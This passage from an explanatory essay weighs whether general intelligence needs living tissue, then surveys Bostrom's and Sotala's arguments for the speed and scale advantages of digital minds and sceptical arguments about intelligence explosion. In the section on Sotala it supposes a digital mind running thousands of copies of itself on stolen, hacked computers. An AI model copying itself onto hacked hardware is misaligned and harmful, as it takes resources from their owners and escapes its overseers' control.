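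1. People could feasibly implement the description in a fundamentally different material, such as silicon instead of living cells.
2. The description is rich enough to account for everything the system is known to be able to do.

Chirimuuta sees no reason why engineers couldn't make modern digital computers out of quite different chemicals, even if they were less efficient. Some hardware is ruled out, since a Babbage engine could never be big and fast enough to run Microsoft Word. But she argues that the brain's abilities couldn't feasibly be reproduced in other materials. Artificial neural networks are feasible but leave out nearly all the brain's chemistry, so they don't account for everything the brain can do. A simulation of the chemistry might account for those abilities, but simulating even one circuit would take far too much computing power.

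Much of the evidence about chemistry comes from the philosophers Peter Godfrey-Smith and Rosa Cao. *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (Seth, 2025) summarises their work. Godfrey-Smith argues that replacing living parts with silicon would inevitably change how a brain behaves, because metabolism, electric fields and fine details of timing all influence its activity. One of Cao's examples is nitric oxide, which neurons use as a signal. It spreads through cell membranes, so silicon neurons would have to detect it at impossibly many places. Neurons also send some pulses partly to protect themselves from a build-up of damaging oxygen compounds, so these pulses do more than carry messages.

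These examples weaken the first step of the neuron replacement argument, but they are less of a problem for a machine that doesn't have to fit into a living brain. Such a machine has no oxygen compounds to clear away, so it doesn't need the pulses that clear them. It needs nitric oxide only if nothing else could play the same part in learning.

Chirimuuta argues more generally that the brain's fine biological details must matter. A signal made with the forearm carries one bit if only "up" and "down" count, and can carry many more if the angle counts, although the reader will make more mistakes. The richer code relies on what an arm in particular can do, so it would be hard to transfer to a candle or a flag. Brains evolved under severe energy limits, so natural selection should have led them to exploit every usable property of living cells. If the fine details made no difference to thinking,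 most of what cells can do would have gone unused.

The argument gives good reason to think that anything as energy-efficient as a brain would have to be built a lot like one, but little reason to think the same of anything as capable as a brain. A machine with a million times the power budget can leave most of the physics of its components unused. It is also unclear how much of the chemistry a model needs. Chirimuuta herself cites a 2018 study by Anton Arkhipov and colleagues, in which an extremely simplified model of part of the visual cortex performed surprisingly well compared with a more detailed one. She leaves it to others to calculate the resources needed to simulate the chemistry of a circuit.

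She concludes that human-like artificial general intelligence isn't feasible on digital hardware. She defines "human-like" narrowly, as achieving the full set of human capacities, including consciousness, by approximating the brain's own algorithms. She allows that neural networks may already process information in an "alien" way that we might want to call intelligence. Whether an intelligence is alien makes no difference under Legg and Hutter's definition, so she has conceded most of what the software camp wants.

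### Biological computation

The neuroscientists Borjan Milinkovic and Jaan Aru think that brains compute, but differently from digital machines. Their summary, published by Research in Estonia as *A new theory of biological computation might explain consciousness* (2026), describes three properties of biological computation. It is hybrid, because sudden events such as pulses happen within continuously changing voltages and chemical concentrations. Its scales are inseparable, so a change in a cell's ion channels alters the computation itself. And its need to save energy shapes what it can represent and how it learns. Chandaria and colleagues point out that engineers deliberately design digital systems to keep the scales separate, which is why a programmer can ignore the transistors.

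In *Analog and hybrid computing in the 21st century* (2026), Frank Delvigne, Alex Fedorec and Daniel Garza propose classifying living systems as a distinct class of analog computers because they use parts that evolved for particular tasks.

None of this rules out simulating the brain. Turing's point about the differential analyser applies to hybrid systems too, because a digital machine only has to be more precise than the noise in the original. When scales are inseparable, a simulation takes a lot of computation, because the programmer can't safely leave out the small ones. Milinkovic and Aru think that new kinds of hardware, not just living tissue, could have all three properties. In Research in Estonia they also say that their doubts about digital AI are about whether it would have a mind, not how capable it can become.

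### Mortal computation and the hardware lottery

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, has suggested deliberately building machines that depend on their material. He calls ordinary computation immortal because a program can outlive the machine it runs on and give exactly the same results on another. Making machines this interchangeable is expensive, because manufacturers have to make billions of transistors to tight tolerances and the chips have to use enough power to keep every 1 from drifting into a 0.

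In *The Forward-Forward Algorithm* (2022), Hinton proposed mortal computation as an alternative, using hardware that would be cheap, analog and irregular. An analog chip can multiply without logic circuits, because the current through a conductor equals the voltage times the conductance. Where several wires meet, the currents add up. Running a neural network is mostly multiplying and adding, so analog hardware could save a great deal of energy.

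But no two chips would behave quite alike, so each would have to learn for itself, adjusting its connections until its outputs were right, whatever its components were really doing. Backpropagation, the usual training method, doesn't suit such a chip because it requires an exact model of the calculation. Hinton's method feeds the network real data and then fake data, and adjusts each layer to respond strongly to the real data and weakly to the fake. The resulting settings would be useless on any other chip. When the chip broke, what it had learned would be lost unless another chip had already been trained on examples of its outputs.

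Adrian Thompson's experiments in the 1990s, which Seth describes, show how closely a solution can depend on one piece of hardware. Thompson used a process modelled on natural selection to find configurations for reprogrammable chips. Some relied on where components were relative to the chip's power supply. Others worked only at a particular room temperature, and Thompson tried to fix this by evolving them in fridges set to different temperatures.

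Seth argues that brains use too little energy to be doing immortal computation, so whatever they compute can't be separated from their tissue. That may well be true of the exact settings in a particular brain. But it doesn't follow that the *abilities* are stuck there. Children learn arithmetic from teachers whose brains are wired differently from theirs, and no one copies a single synapse. (Hinton has since argued that digital systems may be the better form of intelligence, because identical copies can share what they learn.)

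The success of even immortal software depends a lot on the hardware people happen to have. Sara Hooker's *The Hardware Lottery* (2020) argues that a research idea can win because it suits the available chips, not because it is better than its rivals. *The hardware is the software* (Laydevant, Wright and colleagues, 2023) gives examples. Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion, used special-purpose chips and an algorithm that suited them but was not brain-like. The success of neural networks since 2012 has depended on graphics processors, which were made for video games and happen to be very good at multiplying large tables of numbers.

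This shows that the material affects which kinds of intelligence people can build at a given time. Chirimuuta remarks that today's AI models are arguably medium dependent too, as only specialised chips can run them at a feasible cost. But none of this implies that neurons are better than silicon in general. If silicon suits some algorithms and brain tissue suits others, a poor result from copying brains in silicon is weak evidence against silicon. Laydevant and colleagues recommend taking from neuroscience only the principles that don't depend on the physics of cells, such as learning by predicting what comes next, which is how developers train language models.

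### Arguments about consciousness

Seth is mainly concerned with consciousness. He argues that experience is rooted in an organism's efforts to stay alive, down to the level of cells that constantly rebuild themselves. He defines intelligence, however, by what a system does, following Legg and Hutter, so a sufficiently accurate simulation of an intelligent process may itself be intelligent. He leaves open the possibility that some forms of intelligence depend on biological organisation that no computer can simulate well enough.

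The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Do Computers Have the Wrong "Substrate" for Consciousness?*, distinguishes two versions of biological naturalism, the view that consciousness needs a biological substrate. On the first, computers can't be conscious because they can't match some broad ability that consciousness requires. On the second, they could match every such ability and still have no experience, because they are made of the wrong material. Only the first is a claim about intelligence.

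Schwitzgebel says that anyone defending this version of the view would have to name the ability and show that ordinary computers could not realistically achieve it. If frogs are conscious, for example, this version implies that no ordinary computer could match a frog's behaviour. He finds that speculative, because computers are fast enough to approximate analog and parallel processes well. He also notes that quantum computers are good at tasks people are bad at, such as factoring large numbers, so there is little sign that human abilities need quantum hardware.

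Campero, Shiller and colleagues (2025), in *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?*, classify 14 objections to digital consciousness by what they are about. Three concern the relation between a system's inputs and outputs: that consciousness requires an uncomputable ability, that no computer could approximate the brain's close coupling with its environment, and that the task is too complex to carry out in practice. These carry over to intelligence most directly, because each implies that a machine would perform worse. The other eleven concern algorithms or physical make-up, including electromagnetic fields and the causal structure of the hardware. All eleven could be correct about experience without affecting whether a machine can prove a theorem.

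### What ordinary chips had done by December 2026

If brain tissue were necessary for general intelligence, there should be some thinking that programs on ordinary chips can't do. Penrose thought that mathematical understanding was beyond any computer, so mathematics is a good test. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model that solved or made progress on 372 problems. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026), the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt, so it made progress on roughly one in eleven. Retraction Watch reported that OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day over a sign error.

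Later that month, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. According to OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026), this settled other central questions in the same field. The models found the proof on 18 October, and by the next day there was a version for Lean, a program that checks proofs by applying fixed rules. Lean is the kind of mechanical system that Gödel's theorem is about. So such a system can verify whatever insight the proof took, and a program on silicon supplied that insight.

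The results in software are less one-sided. FrontierCode 2.0, a test the company Cognition launched on 27 October 2026, grades changes to a program by whether its maintainers would accept them. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) gives Claude Fable 5.2 a score of 49.1 percent on the test, the best in its comparison.

ARC-AGI-3 tests reasoning in unfamiliar situations. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve all of its environments and the leading AI models scored under 1 percent. In November, Mowshowitz reported that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 79 percent on the standard setup. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 percent on that setup and 100 percent on one adapted for OpenAI's models. The new models run on the same general kind of hardware as the old ones, so silicon can't have been the reason for the low scores in March.

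These results make it very hard to maintain that general intelligence, in the sense of what a system can learn and do, needs living tissue. They don't address whether digital minds work differently from ours or whether they lack experience. Brains also still have three advantages.

The clearest difference between brains and computers is in energy use. Chirimuuta quotes a comparison between a brain's 17 watts and the 2 megawatts of a large computing cluster. The comparison isn't quite fair, since a cluster can serve many users at once, but few people doubt that brains are much more energy-efficient. So far, companies have been willing to pay for the extra energy.

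People also learn from much less data than large language models do. Someone who heard 30,000 words a day would have heard about 220 million by age twenty, while developers train the models on trillions. It is far from clear that the material is responsible for this difference. Thagard blames the models' poor grasp of cause and effect, and one remedy he discusses is better algorithms, which would run on the same chips.

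The material may matter most for bodily skill. Schwitzgebel grants that computers are not yet particularly good at acting in real time in a complicated world, though he thinks the trend suggests they might become good at it. A robot has to carry its power supply, so an inefficient brain would limit it far more than it would limit a data centre. The robot could leave most of the thinking to a data centre and communicate with it by radio, but the signal's round trip would delay its reactions.

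## The case that digital hardware gives machines speed and scale

If a mind could be software, one can argue that it would have the strengths of digital machines. Computers switch quickly, store data exactly and copy it easily, and engineers can keep adding more of them. A program that thought only as well as a person would therefore start with advantages that no person has.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom has done much to spread this argument. Bostrom (2009) suggested in *Superintelligence*, a short piece for the website Edge, that human brain power is arguably the main limit on how fast civilisation develops. If so, faster or more numerous minds could greatly speed up that development. His 2014 book, also called *Superintelligence*, lists ten advantages that digital minds should have over brains, five in hardware and five in software. The research group AI Impacts has reprinted the list as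 *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents*.

### Bostrom's ten advantages

The first advantage of digital hardware is the speed of its components. Neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, while a microprocessor runs at about 2 billion cycles a second, ten million times as fast. In one second, a brain can perform perhaps a hundred steps in sequence. It compensates by doing a huge number of things at once, but many useful algorithms are hard to split up that way.

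Very little happens in one tick of a chip's clock, so a digital mind would not necessarily think ten million times faster. According to *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*, an Nvidia A100 chip needs about 4.5 microseconds to multiply even small tables of numbers. That is more than 6,000 ticks, and a language model does many such multiplications for each token.

Signals also travel faster in machines. Nerve fibres carry them at up to 120 metres per second, while optical links carry them at up to the speed of light, 300 million metres per second. Bostrom calculates that if a signal had to cross a system and return within 10 milliseconds, the system could be no larger than 0.11 cubic metres with nerve fibres, but about 6 × 10^17 cubic metres, the size of a dwarf planet, with optical links. A machine that big couldn't respond as a whole as quickly as its parts do, because a 2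 GHz processor on one side would have to wait 20 million clock cycles for a reply from the other.

The number of parts in a machine can also grow. A human brain has somewhat fewer than 100 billion neurons and has to fit inside a skull, while a computer can fill a warehouse. Size alone doesn't determine intelligence, though, since sperm whales have brains about five times as large as ours. People can hold only four or five items in working memory at once, and Bostrom cites an estimate that an adult's long-term memory holds about a billion bits, a tiny fraction of what the weights of Kimi K2.6 take up. The last group of hardware advantages Bostrom lists includes reliability and lifespan. Transistors make fewer errors than neurons, and they don't get tired after a few hours or decay after a few decades.

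The simplest advantage of software is that it can be copied with everything it has learned, whereas babies don't inherit what their parents learned. Programs are also easier to edit than brains. An experimenter could add simulated neurons to one region, see what happened and undo the change. Copies could swap memories as data files, and a group of them with a common goal could work together without the conflicts of interest that slow down human organisations.

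The last advantage Bostrom lists is new mental machinery. Seeing takes a massive amount of computation, but it feels easy to us because a large part of the brain is dedicated to it. Geometry problems feel hard because we have to solve them with general-purpose thinking. A machine might have equally specialised machinery for engineering or business strategy.

Some of these advantages are less certain than others. Any program can be copied, even if its makers barely understand it. Editing a program usefully requires some understanding of how it works, and nobody yet understands most of what a language model's weights do. Identical programs would share a goal only if that goal concerned the world outside them. If each copy's goal were its own success, the copies would compete.

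### Speed, collective and quality superintelligence

Bostrom uses "superintelligence" for minds that greatly outperform people in nearly every field. He distinguishes three forms, whose definitions Chen (2023) quotes in *From HLAI to Superintelligence*.

A speed superintelligence can do everything a human mind can do, but much faster. At 10,000 times human speed, it could read a book in a few seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. The rest of the world would seem extremely slow to it at that speed, and a one-second pause in a conversation would feel like almost three hours. At a million times human speed, it could do a thousand years of intellectual work in one working day.

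A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds that together vastly outperform any existing system across many general fields. It does best on problems that its members can divide into parts and then solve and check separately. It can improve by adding members or by organising them better.

A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter. Bostrom explains this by comparing people with other animals. An elephant with unlimited time would still not discover calculus, and some things may be similarly out of reach for us.

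*Superintelligence 5*, a set of notes on this chapter for an online reading group, argues that a fast mind can do anything that a comparable group can do. A mind that runs ten times as fast as a person can do ten people's jobs in turn, but ten people can't always match it, because some jobs can't be divided. Ten people looking for one fact on the internet, for example, will be only a bit quicker than one. Groups benefit from varied knowledge, although a single fast mind could try different approaches one after another.

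Bostrom thinks that each form could eventually produce the other two. For example, fast researchers could work out how to build smarter minds. This matters because most of the hardware advantages he lists directly increase speed or numbers, and only a few, such as a larger working memory, directly improve quality.

### What Sotala adds

Sotala (2012) published a similar list in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, two years before Bostrom's book. One difference is that Sotala is interested in small advantages. For example, a mind just 10 percent faster than its rivals gains more than a month of extra thinking time every year.

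Sotala also noted that the number of processors in computers was growing faster than the speed of each processor. Extra processors may not speed up a train of thought if each step depends on the one before. But they might let a mind follow several trains of thought at once, or consider more when making a decision. Sotala cited correlations between brain size and intelligence within humans and rats, and across species, as a sign that extra processors could make a mind smarter in general.

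Better algorithms can matter more than better hardware. On one test problem in production planning, performance improved 43-million-fold between 1988 and 2003. Hardware accounted for a factor of roughly 1,000 and algorithms for roughly 43,000. A mind that could rewrite its own algorithms might therefore improve its performance a lot without new chips.

Sotala compares the cost of copying a digital mind with the cost of raising a person. Raising an American child to 18 cost between $216,000 and $252,000, and the child then needed further training. A copy costs only the hardware it runs on, and it might run on stolen hardware. The largest networks of hacked computers had about 350,000 machines. Sotala supposed that home computers would become a hundred times faster and that a mind would need 10^13 FLOP/s. On those assumptions, a mind that could hack as well as the best criminals of 2012 could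 run 12,000 copies of itself on hacked computers. The number of copies depends heavily on the 10^13 figure, and estimates in the paper range from 10^11 FLOP/s for an efficient program to 10^25 for a detailed copy of a brain.

Other items on the list concern human weaknesses. People get bored, and they often answer an easier question than the one they were asked. They may also have evolved to believe what is socially useful rather than what is true. Sotala suggested that an artificial mind might never have these biases. That was more plausible in 2012 than it is now for language models, which learn from text written by people with those biases.

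Sotala says the whole list depends on hardware continuing to improve and on digital minds being fairly easy to understand and modify. If intelligence turns out to be a large collection of special tricks with no compact theory behind it, self-improvement could be slow.

### The price of a faster mind

The economist Robin Hanson has considered what it would cost to speed up emulations, hypothetical programs that imitate a particular person's brain closely enough to behave as that person would. Brains work in parallel, so an emulation's owner could make it think twice as fast by dividing the work among twice as many processors. In *Scales*, a chapter of his book *The Age of Em*, Hanson argues that cost should therefore rise nearly in proportion to speed, up to a limit he calls the "top cheap" speed. This limit depends partly on how fast simulated neurons can send signals. Signals on a circuit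 board travel at about half the speed of light, roughly a million times faster than in the quickest nerve fibres.

An emulation's memory costs don't rise with its speed. In *Time flies when robots rule the earth*, Grace (2015) explains this with two emulations, Anna and Ben. Anna runs twice as fast as Ben and needs about twice as much computing, but the contents of her brain take up no more memory than his. If computing at human speed costs c per hour and memory costs m per hour, an emulation running at s times human speed costs cs + m per clock hour, or c + m/s per hour of its own experience. So below the top cheap speed, faster emulations cost slightly less per hour of experience.

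Slowing an emulation down saves money until most of the cost is memory. Hanson's middle estimate is that the slowest emulations worth running would be ten billion times slower than people. At that speed, an emulation started at the Big Bang would have experienced about 1.4 years by now.

Language models are a poor fit for Hanson's rule, because each read of the weights from memory serves many users, and giving one user a whole rack speeds up the text only modestly. The top cheap speed of a language model is therefore quite low, and a company that wants much more speed has to run far fewer copies.

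### Pooling what copies learn

Exact copies can also learn together. Steinhardt (2023), in *What will GPT-2030 look like?*, credits this argument to Geoffrey Hinton. It works as follows:

1. Many copies of a model start with identical weights.
2. Each copy has different experiences and calculates how its weights should change in response.
3. A central computer averages the changes and applies the result to every copy.

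Averaging makes sense because each weight has the same function in every copy. No two people's synapses correspond this way, so people have to pass on knowledge through words and examples. Developers already use averaging when they train one model on thousands of chips.

Steinhardt calculates that a million copies learning for one day would gain about 2,500 years of experience. He expects little loss from learning on this scale, because developers routinely train on batches of millions of examples. Adding examples helps much less once a batch exceeds a limit called the critical batch size.

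The 2,500 years would still be very different from 2,500 years of study by one person, because they would consist of a million separate days. If a million people each studied Russian for one day, their combined knowledge would not make one fluent speaker. When a lesson depends on earlier lessons, the copies have to go through many rounds of averaging. Pooling should help most with broad, shallow knowledge, such as how to deal with thousands of rare software faults that any one copy would hardly ever encounter.

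### Forecasts of fast minds in large numbers

Several people have quantified these advantages. Steinhardt's median forecast was that a typical large model in 2030 would work at five times human thinking speed, with a range from half to twenty times. He took human thinking speed to be 380 words per minute, and found that GPT-4 wrote 370 words per minute in April 2023 and a smaller OpenAI model wrote 1,200.

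Steinhardt estimated the number of copies from the computing needed for training, because a company that has just trained a model can use the same chips to run it. The computing that trained GPT-3 would have been enough to run it for about 3,400 years at human speed. Allowing for larger training sets, Steinhardt estimated that the figure for a 2030 model would be 1.8 million years, with a range from 400,000 to 10 million. If training takes up to 1.2 years, the same chips could run about 1.5 million copies at human speed.

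Steinhardt also says that 1.8 million copies running at five times human speed could do all this work in 2.4 months. A copy that runs five times as fast needs at least five times as much computing per second, so the chips used for the training run could run 1.5 million copies at human speed but at most 300,000 at five times human speed. Running 1.8 million copies at that speed would take about six times as much hardware. Under Steinhardt's rule for going faster still, a company can replace k³ copies with one that is k² times as fast. With k = 5, the 300,000 copies would become 2,400, each running at 125 times human speed.

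Steinhardt describes such a model as a "sped-up worker" and warns against imagining a sped-up human, because the model would be bad at some things people find easy. He guesses that it could work for the equivalent of several human days before someone had to reset or redirect it.

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, imagined a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" made up of millions of copies of one model, each taking in information and acting at 10 to 100 times human speed. He based the speed on the models of the time, which could write a page in about 20 seconds. For a page of 400 words, that is 1,200 words per minute, only about three times Steinhardt's figure for human thought. The same model seems much faster when compared with how quickly people write.

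In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Amodei pictured the country as 50 million people, all far more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, appearing around 2027. Fortune (2026) reported that he thought such systems could arrive within one to two years. Even so, he predicted that biology would advance only about ten times faster, because experiments take time.

The most detailed calculation is in Dean's *Compute Forecast* (2025), a supplement to AI 2027, a scenario about the near future of AI. Dean assumes that the leading company will have 15 to 20 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2027 and will use 6 percent of its share to run AI researchers. That would be enough for about a million copies at 50 times human speed, or 500 words per second each.

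A table later in the same forecast gives averages of 600,000 copies and 430 tokens per second for the last quarter of 2027. At three quarters of a word per token, each copy would run at about 32 times human speed. Multiplying the number of copies by their speed relative to humans gives 19 million human-equivalents for these averages and 50 million for the forecast's earlier figures.

Dean also estimates the trade-off between the number of copies and their speed. A thousand of the chips he expects in 2027 could run 440,000 copies of a very large model at 45 tokens per second, or 1,000 copies at 1,350. Making each copy 30 times as fast would therefore cut total output to about a fifteenth. His figures for late 2027 also assume that the best model will shrink from 10 trillion weights to 2 trillion during the year while becoming far more intelligent. He calls his forecast of how companies will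 use their computing power a best guess.

All three forecasts measure thinking speed in words per second. That is reasonable for comparing two versions of one model, but nobody knows how many words a model must write to do the work of one human thought.

### Hutter's objection

Some people expect faster computers to speed up the design of even faster ones. Suppose that computers double in speed every two years, and that the researchers who design them are programs running on them. After the first doubling, the researchers do two years' work in one year, then six months, then three. The intervals add up to four years, when the speed would be infinite. Physical limits would stop this well before then, and Sotala points out that someone still has to build each generation of computers.

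Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, asks whether an explosion in computing speed would also be an explosion in intelligence. He considers a society of minds living in a simulated world, where faster computers speed up everything equally. The inhabitants think twice as fast, but their clocks, colleagues and experiments also run twice as fast, so nothing changes for them. If they can see our world, we appear to slow down, but we don't look any more stupid. They make the same decisions they would have made without the speed-up, so it is hard to say that they have become more intelligent.

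The result is different if only the mind or only its surroundings speed up. If only the surroundings speed up, the mind gets more information before each decision, like a worker whose slow colleagues start answering promptly. If only the mind speeds up, it gets more time to think about each observation. Hutter accepts that both should lead to better decisions, up to a point. A mind can process only so much information, and it can conclude only so much from a small amount.

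Using the extra computing power to add more minds doesn't make any individual smarter. A larger society may invent more per year, and an ant colony seems more intelligent than an ant. But Hutter sees no clear tendency for decisions to improve as more people take part.

He also argues that intelligence can't simply be speed, because people are more intelligent than dogs without being faster. In some worlds, extra speed would soon be useless. For example, someone who already plays noughts and crosses perfectly can't play better by thinking faster. Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence also has a maximum. Hutter says nobody knows how close people are to it, though he doubts we are near.

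The objection applies most directly to speed superintelligence. It shows that a faster society isn't automatically a smarter one, but it does little to weaken Bostrom's claim about what fast minds could do in our world, because we would be part of their surroundings and would not have sped up. Hutter agrees that a mind makes better decisions if it speeds up and its surroundings don't. Even the society that didn't notice its own speedup could produce a thousand years of inventions in one of our years.

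Hutter's doubts about larger groups apply to collective superintelligence, but they concern how well groups decide, and a larger group can still do more work. The doubts don't apply to quality superintelligence, because Bostrom defines it by how well a mind thinks. Hutter's comparison with dogs even supports treating quality superintelligence as a separate form.

How much a fast mind gains in practice depends on how often it has to wait for slower physical processes. For a mind running at 10,000 times human speed, a one-day wait for cells to grow would provide the equivalent of 27 years to think about the results it already had.

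## The case that waiting and coordination cap the gains

Sceptics think the gains from faster and more numerous AIs are limited, because most useful work involves many waits that faster thinking can't shorten, and sharing work among many minds adds delays.

### Amdahl's law

The arithmetic goes back to Gene Amdahl, a computer designer at IBM, who made the point in 1967 about machines with many processors. If a fraction p of a job becomes s times faster and the rest takes as long as before, the whole job becomes faster by a factor of

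1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Suppose a project takes 100 days and the team spends 60 of them thinking. If thinking becomes 100 times faster, the 60 days shrink to 0.6, but the other 40 remain. The project now takes 40.6 days, so it is about 2.5 times faster. Infinitely fast thinking would save only another 0.6 days.

The other 40 days might go on experiments. A crop takes a season to grow, and a drug trial has to last long enough to show whether the patients get better. Tools built for people also take up time. A ten-minute wait for a program to compile would feel like nearly 17 hours to a mind running at 100 times human speed. Some of the time also goes on waiting for other people's decisions, such as a regulator's approval or a customer's signature.

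Amodei guesses that AI would make biology advance about ten times faster. Amdahl's law gives the same figure if nine-tenths of the work speeds up enormously and the other tenth doesn't speed up at all.

The law limits how quickly one job can be finished, but many jobs can still run at once. A million fast minds could run thousands of 40-day projects side by side if someone paid for the laboratories. The law also assumes that the parts of the job stay the same. A team that could think 100 times faster would probably spend more thought on choosing its experiments and run fewer of them.

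### Dividing research among more researchers

Running many projects side by side helps less when they all have the same goal. A factory that doubles its workers, machines and materials can at least double its output by repeating what it already does. But when two research teams do the same work, the second team's results add almost nothing. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, the economist Phil Trammell (2026) argues from this difference that more researchers speed up progress only as far as they can divide the research into different useful tasks, do these at the same time and combine the results.

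In economists' usual models of growth, ideas get harder to find as technology advances, but society puts more resources into finding them. Doubling the number of researchers need not double the rate of progress in these models, but enough researchers could make progress arbitrarily fast. Trammell finds this implausible. No number of today's engineers with today's tools could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find possible improvements, make them and test them, probably several times over.

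Trammell therefore adds another factor, "parallelization technology", meaning whatever lets researchers divide, coordinate and combine their work. An accurate simulator of the factory's production line would count, since it would let engineers test many changes at once. So would software for running teams of AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks over many steps. The effective amount of research is then either the research effort available or the amount that current parallelization technology can put to use, whichever is smaller.

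Trammell thinks that in the past the world was usually short of researchers, so the second quantity seldom mattered. Automation could change that. In the simplest story about self-improving AI, AI researchers find better algorithms, which let the same chips run more AI researchers, who find better algorithms still. What happens next depends on how quickly parallelization technology improves:

1. If it improves at least as fast as research effort grows, the limit makes no difference, and the usual models are right about whether progress explodes.
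2. If it improves more slowly than research effort but faster than technology in general, there is still an explosion, but a slower one.
3. If it improves only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate, but progress doesn't keep accelerating.

Trammell gives two reasons why AI research can't be split into parallel work without limit. One is serial depth, the number of steps that have to wait for earlier steps. More chips allow more training runs at once, but they don't necessarily make any one run shorter. The other is coordination, because a million AI researchers are useful only if they can make plans that don't overlap, learn from each other's results and spread themselves over promising directions. They couldn't avoid planning by trying everything at once. Even if each weight were a single bit, a model with 10 trillion weights would have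 2^(10 trillion) possible settings, and light would take far longer than the age of the universe to cross a memory that held them all.

Trammell also lists reasons why automation could still help a great deal. Each AI researcher could quickly get better at judging which ideas are worth trying. Copies presumably wouldn't leave to start a rival company, and they wouldn't need years of education before joining a project. The copies are currently too alike, and Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to develop quantum mechanics than an Einstein and a Bohr. But engineers may eventually make AI researchers differ from each other more than people do.

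He concludes only that the limit helps determine whether and when an explosion happens, and that hardly anyone has tried to measure it. He proposes giving increasingly large groups of AI agents the same problem, such as making NanoGPT, a small language model, train more efficiently, and the same amount of time to work on it. The fixed period matters because research also slows as a problem gets harder, and a long test would mix the two effects. Repeating the test with better coordination tools would show how far the limit can move.

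There is almost certainly some limit of this kind at any given moment. But how much it caps the gains depends on how fast it rises, and Trammell has no estimate of that.

### Rapid growth over many rounds

The philosopher David Thorstad (2024) is more sceptical. *Against the singularity hypothesis* disputes the claim that self-improving machines will quickly become many times more intelligent than people. In one of Bostrom's models, intelligence takes 7.5 months to double for the first time, but it has grown a thousandfold by 17.9 months and heads towards infinity at month 18. Thorstad thinks that predicting growth like this requires very strong evidence, and he gives four further reasons for doubt.

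Good ideas get harder to find once the easy ones have been found. American regulators approved more than forty new drugs per billion dollars of research in the 1950s, and fewer than one per billion in the 2000s, after adjusting for inflation. Research productivity in chipmaking fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014, so the number of transistors on a chip kept doubling only because companies put in far more money and people.

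Thorstad also points to bottlenecks. If nine-tenths of an algorithm's components can speed up and the rest can't, the algorithm can become at most ten times faster. He also cites physical constraints, such as heat and the size of atoms. And he argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than computing power. In chess, Go, weather forecasting and protein folding, exponential increases in computing have brought only linear improvements in performance. The best chips of 2022 had 33 million times as many transistors as those of 1972, but few people would say that computers had become 33 million times more intelligent.

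This last reason depends heavily on the scale used. Chess ratings, for example, are logarithmic. A lead of 400 points means that a player should score about ten points for every one the opponent scores, and a lead of 800 means a hundred. So a steady rise in rating is also an exponential rise in the odds of winning. Nobody has a natural unit of intelligence that would tell us which description to use. (This is equally awkward for people who predict exponential growth in intelligence.)

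The decline in research productivity is better evidence. But research could still accelerate if the number of researchers grew fast enough to make up for it. Thorstad also allows that the decline may not be a severe problem for research only slightly beyond current knowledge. He argues against growth that continues through many rounds, but a few rapid rounds could still change a great deal.

### Whether thinking can make up for a shortage of chips

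Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) accepts that ideas get harder to find, and examines whether better AI could speed up research enough to outweigh this. It considers AI systems that can do every part of AI research with a fixed stock of chips. If doubling research effort more than doubles the efficiency of AI software, each round of improvement comes faster than the last. Forethought estimates that the efficiency of language models doubles about every six months, and thinks that research effort has probably grown more slowly than this. On those figures, AI could become far more advanced within months, even without more chips.

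The main objection is that AI research needs computing power for experiments as well as thinking, and that the supply of computing power is fixed by assumption. Whether this matters depends on how well one can replace the other. A bakery that runs out of butter can use margarine, but one with a single oven can't bake much more bread by hiring a hundred bakers. Economists call butter and margarine substitutes, and ovens and bakers complements. They often describe the whole range with a formula like this:

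E = (½T^r + ½C^r)^(1/r)

Here E is effective research, T is the amount of thinking and C is the computing power for experiments. All of them start at 1. The number r measures how easily thinking and computing can replace each other. Suppose thinking rises a millionfold while computing stays the same. If r is ½, which makes them good substitutes, effective research rises about 250,000-fold. If r is −1, the formula becomes Amdahl's law for a job that is half thinking, and effective research less than doubles.

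The spending of AI companies from 2014 to 2024 can support either the view that computing and researchers are substitutes or the view that they are complements. Companies such as OpenAI and DeepMind spent a growing share of their research money on computing. Raw computing was getting cheaper relative to researchers' pay, so it looks as if companies were substituting computing for researchers' work. But models were also growing, so experiments close in size to the best models were getting more expensive. If those experiments are the ones that matter, companies were spending more on them because researchers' work couldn't replace them, which suggests complements. The figures for both interpretations are rough.

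The dispute is largely about whether researchers can learn from small experiments what will work in a large model. If they can, very clever researchers could make progress with the chips they have. Forethought also replies that better algorithms have reduced the computing power needed for experiments and training runs, and could keep doing so. That would help less if companies used the freed computing power to train larger models, because a full-sized experiment would then take up as large a share of their computing power as before.

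Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress* made a less formal case for scepticism in response to AI 2027. It argued that AI research depends on poking around in data and following hunches, and that companies were unlikely to let AI researchers use billions of dollars' worth of computing as they pleased. It forecast a lot of progress but no obvious acceleration, and certainly not the hundredfold speed-up described in AI 2027.

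Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* reports that in November 2026 the research organisation METR estimated that AI was speeding up AI research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. By Amdahl's law, a factor of 1.9 is possible only if AI has sped up at least 47 percent of the work. A 1.9-fold speedup is a clear acceleration, but it is far less than a hundredfold one.

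### Work that splits easily

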